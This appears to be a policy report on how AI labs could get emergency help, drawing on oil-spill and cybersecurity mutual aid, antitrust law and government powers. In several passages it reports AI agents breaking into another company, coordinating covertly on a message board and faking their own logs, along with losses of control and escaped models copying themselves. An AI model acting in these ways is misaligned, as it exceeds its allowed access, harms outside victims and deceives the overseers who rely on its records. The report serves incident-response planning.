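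Diagnosing a faulty model is more like the work on the Macondo well, because both require confidential data and rare expertise. Rival oil companies had much less to offer on the well until they saw a detailed plan. An AI cooperative with its own staff would reduce labs' worry that rivals' employees might see their secrets, but its staff would have to know the most capable models well, and each lab builds those differently.

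An oil spill is also easier to see than some AI incidents. Once oil reached the beaches, BP could hardly deny that it needed help, and underwater video eventually showed everyone that the flow had stopped. OpenAI's agents used their message board for weeks before the company understood what it meant. If a lab has lost a copy of its weights, it may have nothing like that video to show that the danger is over. The wrong flow estimates suggest this would be a serious problem, since responders struggled to measure even a leak they could watch.

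US law also makes it clear who pays for an oil spill. *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Hagerty and Ramseur, 2010) explains that BP was responsible for capping the well and paying for the clean-up because it held the lease. BP could afford this, and expected the spill to cost it about $41 billion in total. After an AI incident, the developer, the company running the model and the person misusing it might each blame the others, and a thief who stole the weights probably couldn't pay. Labs can agree among themselves who reimburses a helper, but a private agreement cannot take away a victim's right to sue that helper. Only a law can do that, and legislators would find it hard to copy the clause that passes the cost to the responsible party until they decide who that party is.

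Oil responders get regular practice because small spills are common. Serious AI incidents are rarer, but OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control during testing, so a shared team could probably train on minor incidents. The team would need to work much faster than oil responders do. It would also face a problem they never have, because an AI system might read the team's messages and change its behaviour.

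AI labs have much the same reason to cooperate as oil companies. A disaster at one lab could lead a government to halt work at all of them, just as the American government stopped BP's rivals from drilling after BP's accident. But the American regulators who made oil companies arrange help in advance could refuse them permission to drill. A lab doesn't need a federal permit to train a model, so regulators have nothing similar to withhold.

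## How does mutual aid work in cybersecurity?

An organisation under cyberattack can get help from its peers, volunteers, hired firms or governments, and some organisations have agreed on the terms in advance. Cyberattacks are a closer comparison for AI incidents than oil spills are, because helpers have to look inside confidential systems and the attacker can react to the helpers' actions. Rivals and foreign states have often helped when asked, but there is much less evidence that their help ended an attack sooner.

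American power companies run Cyber Mutual Assistance, a standing programme for lending one another specialists. The Conficker Working Group was a volunteer coalition formed in 2009 to fight a single malicious program. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve pays private firms to be on call for governments. Costa Rica seems to have had no comparable arrangement when ransomware crippled its government in 2022, and it accepted help from several countries and companies.

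| | Cyber Mutual Assistance | Conficker Working Group | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Costa Rica, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Member utilities | No formal rule; members recruited the people they needed | National cyber authorities, the EU's own cyber team, approved non-EU countries | The national government |
| Who answers | Other members, if they choose | Security firms, Microsoft, researchers, internet registries | Vetted private companies | Foreign governments and technology companies |
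| Who directs the work | The utility that asked | About a dozen core members, by consensus | The authority that asked, under a contract with the company | The Costa Rican government |
| What stays confidential | Whatever the members' non-disclosure agreement covers | Data on infected computers, with controlled access | Incident details, users and services | No published terms |
| Who pays | The requester reimburses the helper | Each member bears its own costs | The EU budget | Helpers, for what they donated |

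### Power companies

Electric utilities have long lent one another repair crews after storms. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which utility executives work with the US government, adapted the idea for cyberattacks about ten years ago. The resulting programme has more than 190 members, which together serve over 85% of American electricity and gas customers.

Joining is free. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, tells members to appoint a coordinator and sign a mutual non-disclosure agreement before an incident occurs. NRECA's *Cyber Mutual Assistance Program* says electric cooperatives of any size can join, including those too small to employ many specialists.

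A utility under attack can ask one, several or all of the coordinators for help. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2017) describes the help as voluntary, advisory and short-term, and says it can include people, services or equipment. The requester reimburses the helper's costs, according to the American Public Power Association, and members can get to know one another at two meetings a year.

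It is sensible to make help voluntary, because hackers who attack one utility may attack its neighbour next, and the neighbour may need its own specialists. If helpers only advise, the requester stays in charge of its own network.

AI labs would find these terms harder to accept because they compete for the same customers. Most utilities serve separate areas, so a utility that admits a weakness to another is unlikely to lose customers over it.

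The American Public Power Association's *What is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* (2026) emphasises that members of the programme choose when and how to take part. The large membership shows that utilities are willing to prepare, but there is little public evidence of how often they have used the programme or whether it has shortened an attack.

### Labels for shared information

A non-disclosure agreement sets general rules, but responders also need to know what they may do with a particular message. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The sender picks one of five labels:

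- **Red:** only the individual recipients may have the information.
- **Amber+Strict:** recipients may share it within their own organisation, with people who need to know.
- **Amber:** recipients may also share it with clients who need it to protect themselves.
- **Green:** recipients may share it within their wider professional community, but not publicly.
- **Clear:** anyone may have it.

In July, Hugging Face could have used Amber+Strict to share its list of suspicious servers and accounts with the major labs without letting them pass it to customers or the press.

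The labels save time because responders don't have to negotiate over every message. But they aren't legally binding, and they work only if the recipients are trustworthy. A sender worried about a lawsuit still needs a contract or legal privilege.

### Rivals against Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, and infected millions of unpatched computers. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, describes how competing companies worked together against it.

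Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for new instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those addresses to take command of the computers that reached it, so defenders had to block all 250.

Researchers worked out how the worm generated the addresses, so they could predict each day's list. But different organisations, called registries, control addresses with different endings, such as .com and .biz, so no single company could block them all. Blocking was also expensive, and an earlier attempt to keep blocking Srizbi, another network of infected computers, had failed because of the cost.

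In late January 2009, Microsoft asked for help from Neustar, the registry for .biz. Neustar's Rodney Joffe then asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed.

Many of the group's core members knew one another from earlier investigations. They organised themselves in early February at a conference in Atlanta on threats to the same naming system. By the time Microsoft announced the group on February 12, the members had registered every Conficker address for the next ten days. They had worried that China might not cooperate, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly after a public holiday.

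The members included Symantec, McAfee and Kaspersky, which sold competing security software. They sent the infected computers' traffic to servers that recorded which machines connected. They chose Georgia Tech, a university, to hold the data because it was neutral. Some companies restricted how others could use the data they contributed. These restrictions mattered commercially because the data identified infected companies, which were possible customers for clean-up services.

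Joffe and Microsoft's T.J. Campana led the group at different times, but neither could give orders. Members told the Rendon Group that deciding by consensus had kept the coalition together because no company felt overruled by a rival.

The author soon responded with a version that, from April 1, would generate 50,000 addresses a day with 116 different endings. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to help. ICANN wrote to them using whatever contacts it could find. Most agreed, although a few said their national rules forbade it and one registry accused ICANN of threatening it. According to the Rendon Group, the defenders blocked all the addresses on April 1.

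### Where the Conficker group fell short

In March, largely through human error, the defenders failed to register two or three addresses, so more computers downloaded the new version. Nearly a million eventually did. The volunteers had little time to check their lists because many had full-time jobs elsewhere. Members later recommended hiring two or three people to keep track of daily tasks.

By late March the main mailing list had at least 300 people on it, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group had begun splitting into smaller teams, which made it easier to vet people and get work done. But the teams did not always tell one another what they were doing.

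The US government contributed little directly, although it funded the research institute SRI, which analysed the worm. One member of the group described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Others complained that officials took information from the group and gave none back.

Of the four arrangements, this one has the best evidence that cooperation limited an incident. When the defenders missed a few addresses, infected computers used them to download the new version, so the blocking evidently mattered. Still, nobody knows what the author wanted to do with the computers. The new version could also receive updates directly from other infected machines, so blocking addresses can't fully explain why the author never used it for a bigger attack. The Rendon Group relied heavily on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed its draft.

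The group also left at least five million computers infected. It had concentrated on cutting them off from the author. Members who thought it should also have cleaned them up called that effort an "absolute failure". The work had no agreed end date, and some national registries eventually decided to stop blocking the newer version's addresses, partly because of the cost.

The work may also have helped other criminals. One member thought Zeus, another malicious program, had spread so widely because everyone was busy with Conficker. Volunteers from rival AI labs could have the same problem if two models caused trouble at the same time.

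### The EU's reserve of private responders

The European Union set up its Cybersecurity Reserve under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025. That August, the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the reserve with €36 million from the EU budget, equivalent to about €1.3 million for each of the 27 member states.

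ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains that private companies supply the responders. If no emergency requires them, ENISA can use the time it has paid for on training and other preparation. This makes it easier to justify paying people to wait, which any reserve for AI incidents would also have to do.

A company must apply to the Reserve through its national cyber authority. The authority has to describe the victim, the likely damage, the help it wants and what it has already done, and it must first have taken all appropriate steps itself. ENISA must reply within 48 hours, although the responders may take longer to arrive. If several requests compete, ENISA and the Commission compare factors such as the severity of each incident and the risk of its spreading to other countries. If requests tie, a member state has priority over other applicants.

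Each deployment needs a contract that sets out liability, and ENISA prepares templates for these contracts. The Act protects the Commission, ENISA and the authority that asked for help from contractual liability for damage the service causes to third parties. It does not give the private responders the same protection.

Everyone involved may share only the information the work requires, using the Traffic Light Protocol where appropriate. A member state must report the results and lessons to the Commission, ENISA and networks of national cyber teams within two months of the end of a deployment. The reports help others learn from an attack, but a lab might worry about how many officials would read about its weaknesses.

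The Act also offers grants when one member state sends technical help to another. In justified cases the money can cover costs from before the application, so the helper can start work without applying first.

An AI lab would face two further obstacles. A member state can use the Reserve only for organisations in critical sectors, which include cloud services and data centres, so a lab's eligibility could depend on what else it sells. The Reserve also generally relies on companies under European control, though the Act allows exceptions when the necessary expertise isn't available in Europe and the security risk is acceptable. ENISA would probably need such an exception for an incident involving one of the most capable models, since most of the people who understand them work for American companies.

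### What the Reserve has done so far

The EU first deployed the Reserve outside its borders in Moldova, before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. The Moldovan government had asked for help against Russian interference after the United States cut funding for several of its cybersecurity projects. Pup's *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova’s 2025 Elections* describes the deployment as a turning point in the EU's ability to protect its neighbours.

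It is harder to say what the EU responders achieved, because Moldova's own staff were defending the same systems and the public evidence does not separate the two groups' work. On election day, attackers flooded Moldovan websites with traffic. The authorities responded by blocking an entire hosting platform, which took about 4,000 sites offline. Anticoruptie.md's *The September DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that core services survived but that the attack exposed deep weaknesses.

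Secrecy makes the Reserve hard to judge. Pisonero Hernández reported in May 2026 that ENISA would not disclose who had used the Reserve or what services they had received (*European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*). Moldova was then the only non-EU country to have benefited. Member states may also have used it without the public knowing.

Countries outside the EU need approval to receive help. Approval lasts at most a year and is meant to ensure that they have prepared properly and that helping them fits EU foreign policy. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) proposed renewing Moldova's access from July 15. The Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026) reports that Ukraine also gained access that month. These approvals settle eligibility before an emergency, but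 they don't show that any country has received help.

Officials have also practised requesting help. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* describes an exercise with simulated attacks on ports and railways, in which participants had to follow ENISA's procedure for calling out the Reserve. The Commission must evaluate the Reserve by February 5, 2027, including how quickly ENISA answers requests and how long responders take to deploy. Those figures would be useful, but they wouldn't prove that a quick arrival ended an incident sooner.

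### Costa Rica's helpers

In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million, which the government refused to pay. The ministry took its tax and customs systems offline, and customs officers went back to working on paper. Conti also attacked other public bodies, and President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on May 8, the day he took office.

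The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft were among those that helped Costa Rica. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, part of its intelligence service, supplied microCLAUDIA, a tool designed to stop ransomware from running. The US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders. In March 2023 the United States promised $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's defences.

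Little of this help could have restored the finance ministry's computers. The Spanish tool was most useful on machines the attackers hadn't yet locked, and the reward was meant to help catch criminals. The $25 million came almost a year after the first attack. Foreign experts may have sped up the repairs, but there is no good public evidence of how much time they saved.

Costa Rica's main tax and customs systems returned only in June, about two months after the attack. On May 31, after foreign help had begun, another criminal group attacked the social security agency that runs the public hospitals, and thousands of patients missed appointments. The recovery might have taken even longer without outside help, but a country can receive many offers and still be in serious trouble for weeks, as Costa Rica was.

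### Google's request to the NSA

In January 2010, Google announced that intruders operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. About three weeks later, the Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google had asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help it analyse the attack and improve its defences. The NSA spies on foreign communications and also protects US government systems.

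According to the Post, Google approached the NSA soon after the attack, but the two took weeks to negotiate terms. The planned agreement would let them share information about the attack without giving the NSA access to users' searches or emails. It was not clear who would pay for the work or direct it. A standing agreement could have saved those weeks, although Google had already discovered the intrusion itself and may mainly have wanted help preventing the next one.

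The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, later asked the NSA for records of the arrangement. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. The court accepted that companies might hesitate to contact the NSA if their requests could become public. Because of the same secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency's help was useful.

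Google also had reason to be wary of the NSA's help, although the agency was best able to explain a foreign intrusion. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had been secretly copying data from links between Google's data centres abroad. The report was based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

### When the intruder is the lab's own model

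The companies that fought the Conficker worm could all study it because it kept reaching their own computers. SRI published an analysis before any of its researchers had joined their group. If the intruder is a lab's own model, outsiders may see only what the model does. The lab keeps the model's weights secret because they are among the most valuable things it owns.

Security firms routinely exchange samples of malicious software, but a lab can't safely hand out its model's weights in the same way. A Red label would not stop a dishonest recipient from keeping a copy and running it, so helpers would usually have to study the model on the lab's own machines.

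Containment requires less disclosure. The Conficker group blocked addresses without seeing Microsoft's source code. A lab could similarly send cloud companies and other platforms the account names, server addresses and stolen passwords its model was using, so they could lock the model out of their systems. Labs already exchange some security information, so part of the necessary network exists.

Chatham House proposes that allied countries set up rapid-response teams of AI experts, partly modelled on those that handle cyberattacks. It also notes that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. A government team could therefore arrive within hours but still depend on the lab to tell it what the model can do.

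A lab's position would also differ from that of a utility or Costa Rica's government, because its model might be attacking other people. Mutual aid in cybersecurity mostly goes to victims. If an escaped model attacked a European hospital, the hospital's government could ask the Reserve for help, but the lab might not qualify, even if responders could stop the attack fastest from inside its network. A strict non-disclosure agreement would also be harder to justify, because the victims would need some of the same information to protect themselves.

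The lab's own AI tools may be unreliable too. If two of its models gave the same explanation, that would be weak confirmation, because both might have the same flaw as the intruder. The Rendon Group describes a similar danger with Conficker, when officials repeated researchers' early findings without naming the source. Readers could mistake the repetition for an independent analysis.

False logs could mislead even a sound model, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own records in July. A cloud company or a victim with separate records could give the lab evidence its model never had a chance to alter.

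## Could rival AI labs help one another?

Rival labs could help one another, and six of the largest AI companies already exchange warnings about flaws and threats. Their agreement covers only sharing information, not lending engineers or computing power. OpenAI's published account of the July 2026 response doesn't list any rival as having helped. American competition law is a smaller obstacle than labs might expect, because one statute expressly lets competitors help each other against cyber threats. But Congress has let that statute lapse twice, and it will expire again on December 11, 2026, unless lawmakers extend it.

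### What a rival could supply

| Help | What the requester exposes | What the helper exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of attack, such as server addresses and stolen passwords | That it has an incident, and perhaps who its customers are | Whether the same intruder has reached it |
| Knowledge of a similar failure | What its model did, and possibly how it trained the model | An incident it may not have disclosed |
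| A model without the fault, for reading logs | Logs, code and the faulty model's written reasoning | Answers that the requester could use to train its own models |
| Computing power | Data, and also the weights if the faulty model has to run there | Capacity it needs itself, and a possible way into its network |
| Engineers on loan | Training methods and unreleased models | Its own methods, and staff whom the requester might hire |

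Indicators are the easiest help to give, but knowledge of a similar failure may be the most valuable, because often only another lab has it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, note that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. If a lab asks a rival whether its agents have ever done the same, the rival might answer at once, or it might search its records and find a problem it had missed, though its lawyers may not want it to answer in writing.

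Rival AI companies already rent computing power to each other. Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI signed up for Google's cloud in 2025, so in some cases the contracts, billing and security checks are already in place. A cloud company might still reasonably refuse to run a model that had just broken out of someone else's network. It would be safer to lend machines for analysing logs and leave the faulty model where it is.

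A lab lending a model would need to relax its safety filters so the model could read attack commands, as providers already do for vetted defenders. Labs also generally forbid competitors from using a model's answers to train their own models. The borrowing lab would have to promise to use the answers only for the emergency, and the lending lab could record the requests to check that it kept the promise.

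Labs could adapt the rules they are writing for independent experts to cover engineers on loan from rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out a continuing role inside the company for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, none of which is a rival lab. The protocols provide for a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, all of which would matter even more for a competitor's staff.

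METR also works inside Anthropic, so it may see the same fault at both companies. It would presumably need permission from both before telling either one. If labs gave that permission in advance, one lab's experience could help another without any engineer visiting a competitor.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on March 28, 2025, after its staff had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. The Forum still had only six members when its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese lab.

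As described in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary and covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in its training data.
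- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share likely attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

A company that receives information may use it for only nine purposes: improving its threat detection, monitoring, safeguards, model evaluations and safety research, developing models more safely, writing internal safety guidance, looking for weaknesses in its own systems, and preparing for incidents. The Frontier Model Forum defines preparing for incidents as strengthening response plans by identifying procedures and countermeasures "in advance". A member could still use a rival's warning during an attack, because the terms on threat detection and on fixing its own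 systems would allow it.

The agreement seems to be in use. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures in the first year, and used them to improve their models. The Forum also drew on the agreement to write guidance and build test data for prompts about biology and cybersecurity that could serve good or bad purposes. The Forum gives no figures and the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders must rely on its account of how much they helped.

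Sharing warnings falls far short of emergency help. If a member warned the others that its agents had been passing messages through a software server, another member could check its own servers the same afternoon. But the Forum's published terms do not provide for lending machines or sending engineers, and they do not specify who would direct the engineers or pay for them.

The agreement also would not have connected Hugging Face with OpenAI in July, because only members can take part and Hugging Face is not one. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, but it would start with other companies that develop the most capable models, which would still leave out many likely victims. Even among members, an incident in which a lab's own agents attack someone else does not fit the agreement's categories well. The "threats" category covers attacks on AI models, so the lab would probably have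 to treat the incident as a capability of concern.

### What labs have promised and tried

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it if the rival was a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

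In this clause, OpenAI promised to help a rival that was about to build AGI. A lab whose model had escaped might not be close to AGI, and OpenAI could decide that the lab was not safety-conscious enough to qualify. The clause was meant to prevent a race in the final stage of AGI development, and it has no procedure for emergencies.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by its charter's promise to step aside. On April 26, 2026, the company published new principles without that clause, and Euronews (2026) pointed out that they do not mention stepping aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise, since any developer could count as an AGI effort, but it is a prediction and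 does not commit OpenAI to any particular action. Altman does not say that the principles replace the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June.

OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to practical cooperation in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to go along with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts, which kept their error rate low but made them less useful.

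Each company reached the other's models through the ordinary developer API, with some external safeguards relaxed, so neither had to hand over weights. An emergency helper could work the same way. But the models were already on sale, the labs had chosen the timing, and neither was trying to stop an attack. Relations between the labs were also fragile. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety tests.

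Labs have also cooperated against a shared opponent. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that relies on a Bloomberg report, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that copy their models by collecting large numbers of answers, a practice called distillation. This is closer to emergency help than the 2025 tests were, because the labs were responding to a continuing threat. They also had an easy reason to agree, since each was losing something to the same outsiders.

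In July 2026, executives at other companies mostly asked OpenAI for information. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the rival lab Thinking Machines, called for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking, or whether the agents under it had drifted from its goals. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said the whole industry needed to prepare for more such incidents. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports these demands but no offer of engineers or equipment.

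OpenAI published its technical report a month later, which let rivals learn from the incident but was too late for them to help with it. One lab could have helped another privately, and the confidentiality that makes labs willing to share would also keep the public from finding out.

### What competition law forbids

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts generally treat deals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other kinds of cooperation by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

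Telling a rival which server is attacking it carries little risk under these rules. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise competition concerns. But conversations during an emergency can easily stray into business plans. An engineer explaining why a repair will take six weeks may also reveal when the lab plans to release its next model. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them at the time, which left lawyers with less guidance.

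Some useful emergency measures are legally risky. If several labs found the same dangerous fault, the safest course might be for all of them to stop offering the affected models until they had fixed it. A court could see a joint promise to do this as an agreement to limit output, though each lab can lawfully decide to stop on its own.

A lab that lends engineers will also want the requester to promise not to hire them. The Justice Department has prosecuted some no-hire agreements between employers as crimes, but such a promise may be lawful if it is a reasonably necessary part of genuine cooperation. The labs therefore have good reason to have lawyers write the promise before an incident and limit it to the engineers on loan.

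### The exemption for fighting cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk when the emergency is a cyberattack. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators or defensive measures. The exemption also covers "assistance relating to the prevention, investigation, or mitigation of a cybersecurity threat", which seems broad enough to include engineers and computing power.

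The Act also allows a company to monitor another company's systems, or run defensive tools on them, if the owner consents in writing. Rival labs could sign that consent in advance and specify which systems it covers. Before sharing an indicator, a lab must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. A company that receives an indicator must respect any lawful limits the sender places on its use.

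The main limit on the exemption is the definition of a threat. Under the U.S. Code (2020), a threat has to involve an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would easily meet that definition. A model that had helped someone design a pathogen probably would not, even though the emergency could be worse. A model that deceives its operators without attacking any system is also a doubtful case.

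According to PolicyRisk's *Title 6 Domestic Security*, the Act's exemption does not permit competitors to fix prices or divide up markets. A joint decision to withdraw models could therefore still cause legal trouble if it looked more like a deal to limit competition than a defence against an attack. The American exemption also does not protect labs from European competition law.

As of December 5, 2026, the exemption is in force for only six more days. The Act first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through temporary funding bills. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses. A September bill set the current deadline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

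Members of both parties support a longer renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, is blocking it. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul wants to add a ban on government pressure to restrict speech on social media. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to bypass the dispute by extending the protections to 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

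Existing sharing groups seem to have coped. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence, told Roll Call that sharing hadn't changed much. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. AI labs setting up mutual aid would be in that position. Daniel also wants Congress to update the Act's definitions for AI, for example to cover distillation, although many existing definitions could arguably apply already.

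A lapse in legal protection could disrupt emergency help more than routine warnings. A company can hold back a warning until Congress restores the protection, but an engineer may be halfway through repairing a rival's systems when it ends. One Senate bill would have covered the first lapse retroactively. Labs can't rely on Congress to do that, so they would need to agree in advance whether work continues during a lapse.

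### Section 708 and the pandemic

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, offers a second route. It lets the federal government bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement in support of national defence, which the Act defines to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A company that acts in good faith under the agreement has a defence against antitrust claims and some claims for breach of contract. Congress exempted section 708 from the expiry date that applies to most of the Act.

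This could cover AI emergencies that have nothing to do with hacking, provided officials found a sufficient threat to national defence. It could also support coordinated action that would look suspicious if labs arranged it privately. But labs cannot start the process themselves, and the Attorney General, after consulting the head of the FTC, has to find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not reasonably achieve the purpose. Federal officials have to attend the meetings, and participants have to keep records.

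The government used section 708 during COVID-19, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set up an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. It took effect on August 17, 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. FEMA then needed more detailed plans of action for particular goods and published the first, for protective equipment, in December.

The Justice Department helped some companies much faster. In early April 2020, within about a week of a request, it sent five medical distributors a letter saying it did not intend to challenge their joint work with the government on supplies. The letter covered only the department's own plans, so a private company could still sue, but it gave the distributors enough confidence to work together months before FEMA's agreement existed.

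An AI emergency could be over before FEMA began work on a section 708 agreement, so the agreement would be useful only if officials and labs had completed it beforehand. A fast letter from the Justice Department would be a reasonable backup for cases nobody had planned for, but even a one-week wait for the letter would be longer than OpenAI's agents spent inside Hugging Face's production systems.

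### Would a rival want to help?

A lab can gain from a competitor's trouble because customers may switch, engineers may look for new jobs, and the competitor may have to pause its next model. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might have come more slowly without the intense rivalry between the two companies. Neither would readily give up an advantage over the other.

On the other hand, a disaster at one lab could bring lawsuits, lost customers and government restrictions for every lab, as BP's blowout did for other oil companies. If such a disaster would cost a rival $20 billion, help that reduced the chance of it by one percentage point would be worth $200 million to that rival. The rival would lose by helping if its engineers' time, the secrets it put at risk and the business it gave up were together worth more than that.

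The numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that self-interest favours helping in the worst emergencies and discourages it in smaller ones. A lab may have to ask for help before anyone knows how serious its emergency is. When several labs could help, each would prefer that another send its engineers, since all of them benefit if the disaster doesn't happen.

There is still little evidence that one lab's failure harms the others, so executives who expect a rival's accident to affect only the rival do not yet have much reason to change their minds. Five AI companies are defendants in the same lawsuit over losses of control, and European officials have questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic had incidents of its own, so the questioning it faced was not simply a result of OpenAI's mistake. July's incident did not lead the American government to stop other labs from training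 models.

That makes a standing agreement more promising than an appeal for help during an incident. Before an incident, each lab has to consider that it might be the one in trouble, so it can agree to help others in exchange for getting help later. The agreement is less attractive to a lab that thinks it is safer than the others, because it would expect to give more help than it received. It may also worry that careless labs will take more risks if they can count on a rescue. This second worry seems weaker, since a rescued lab would still face lawsuits and embarrassment.

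Investment could give some rivals a stronger reason to help than goodwill does. Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would lose money if a disaster ruined the lab it backed. All three investors also have large computing clusters and already do business with those labs. A lab in trouble would probably find it easier to ask for help from a competitor that owns part of it than from one that would profit from its collapse.

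## What help can a lab get from its own government, and can it refuse?

A lab's own government can send cybersecurity responders, test its models and use legal powers on its behalf, but few officials know how to stop a malfunctioning AI model. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, a lab can usually decline the help, but it must comply with a warrant or, in the EU, a formal demand for information. A Chinese lab would have little room to refuse anything.

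| | Whom a lab would call | What they can supply | What the government can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA, the FBI and CAISI | Cyber responders, criminal investigators, model testers | Evidence, through subpoenas and warrants; limits on exports |
| European Union | A national cyber team for help, the AI Office to report | Technical advice and support | Documents, access to models, withdrawal from the market, fines |
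| United Kingdom | The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute | Cyber responders, model testers | Broad emergency regulations, as a last resort |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration and its technical centre, CNCERT | Coordination and technical response | Reports, safety checks, use of private property |

### Whom an American lab would call

No American agency is in charge of the response to an AI emergency. A lab would probably start with the two that handle cyberattacks. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps victims secure their systems, and the FBI leads the investigation of the attackers.

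CISA sends responders free of charge to companies that ask for them, and it can warn other likely victims. It can give orders to civilian federal agencies but can't force a private lab to admit CISA staff. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, and its responders know more about networks than about AI models.

CISA has practised responding to an AI incident with AI companies. In June 2024, more than 50 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, spent four hours on a simulated incident at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that they explored how government and industry could share information about threats. CISA kept the scenario secret, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone practised lending staff or stopping a model.

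The FBI may be most useful to a lab because it can get legal authority to act on other people's computers. In 2021 a court let the FBI delete hackers' programs from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers without asking the owners first. If a model had left copies of itself on strangers' machines, a lab could not lawfully remove them itself, but the FBI might get a warrant to do so.

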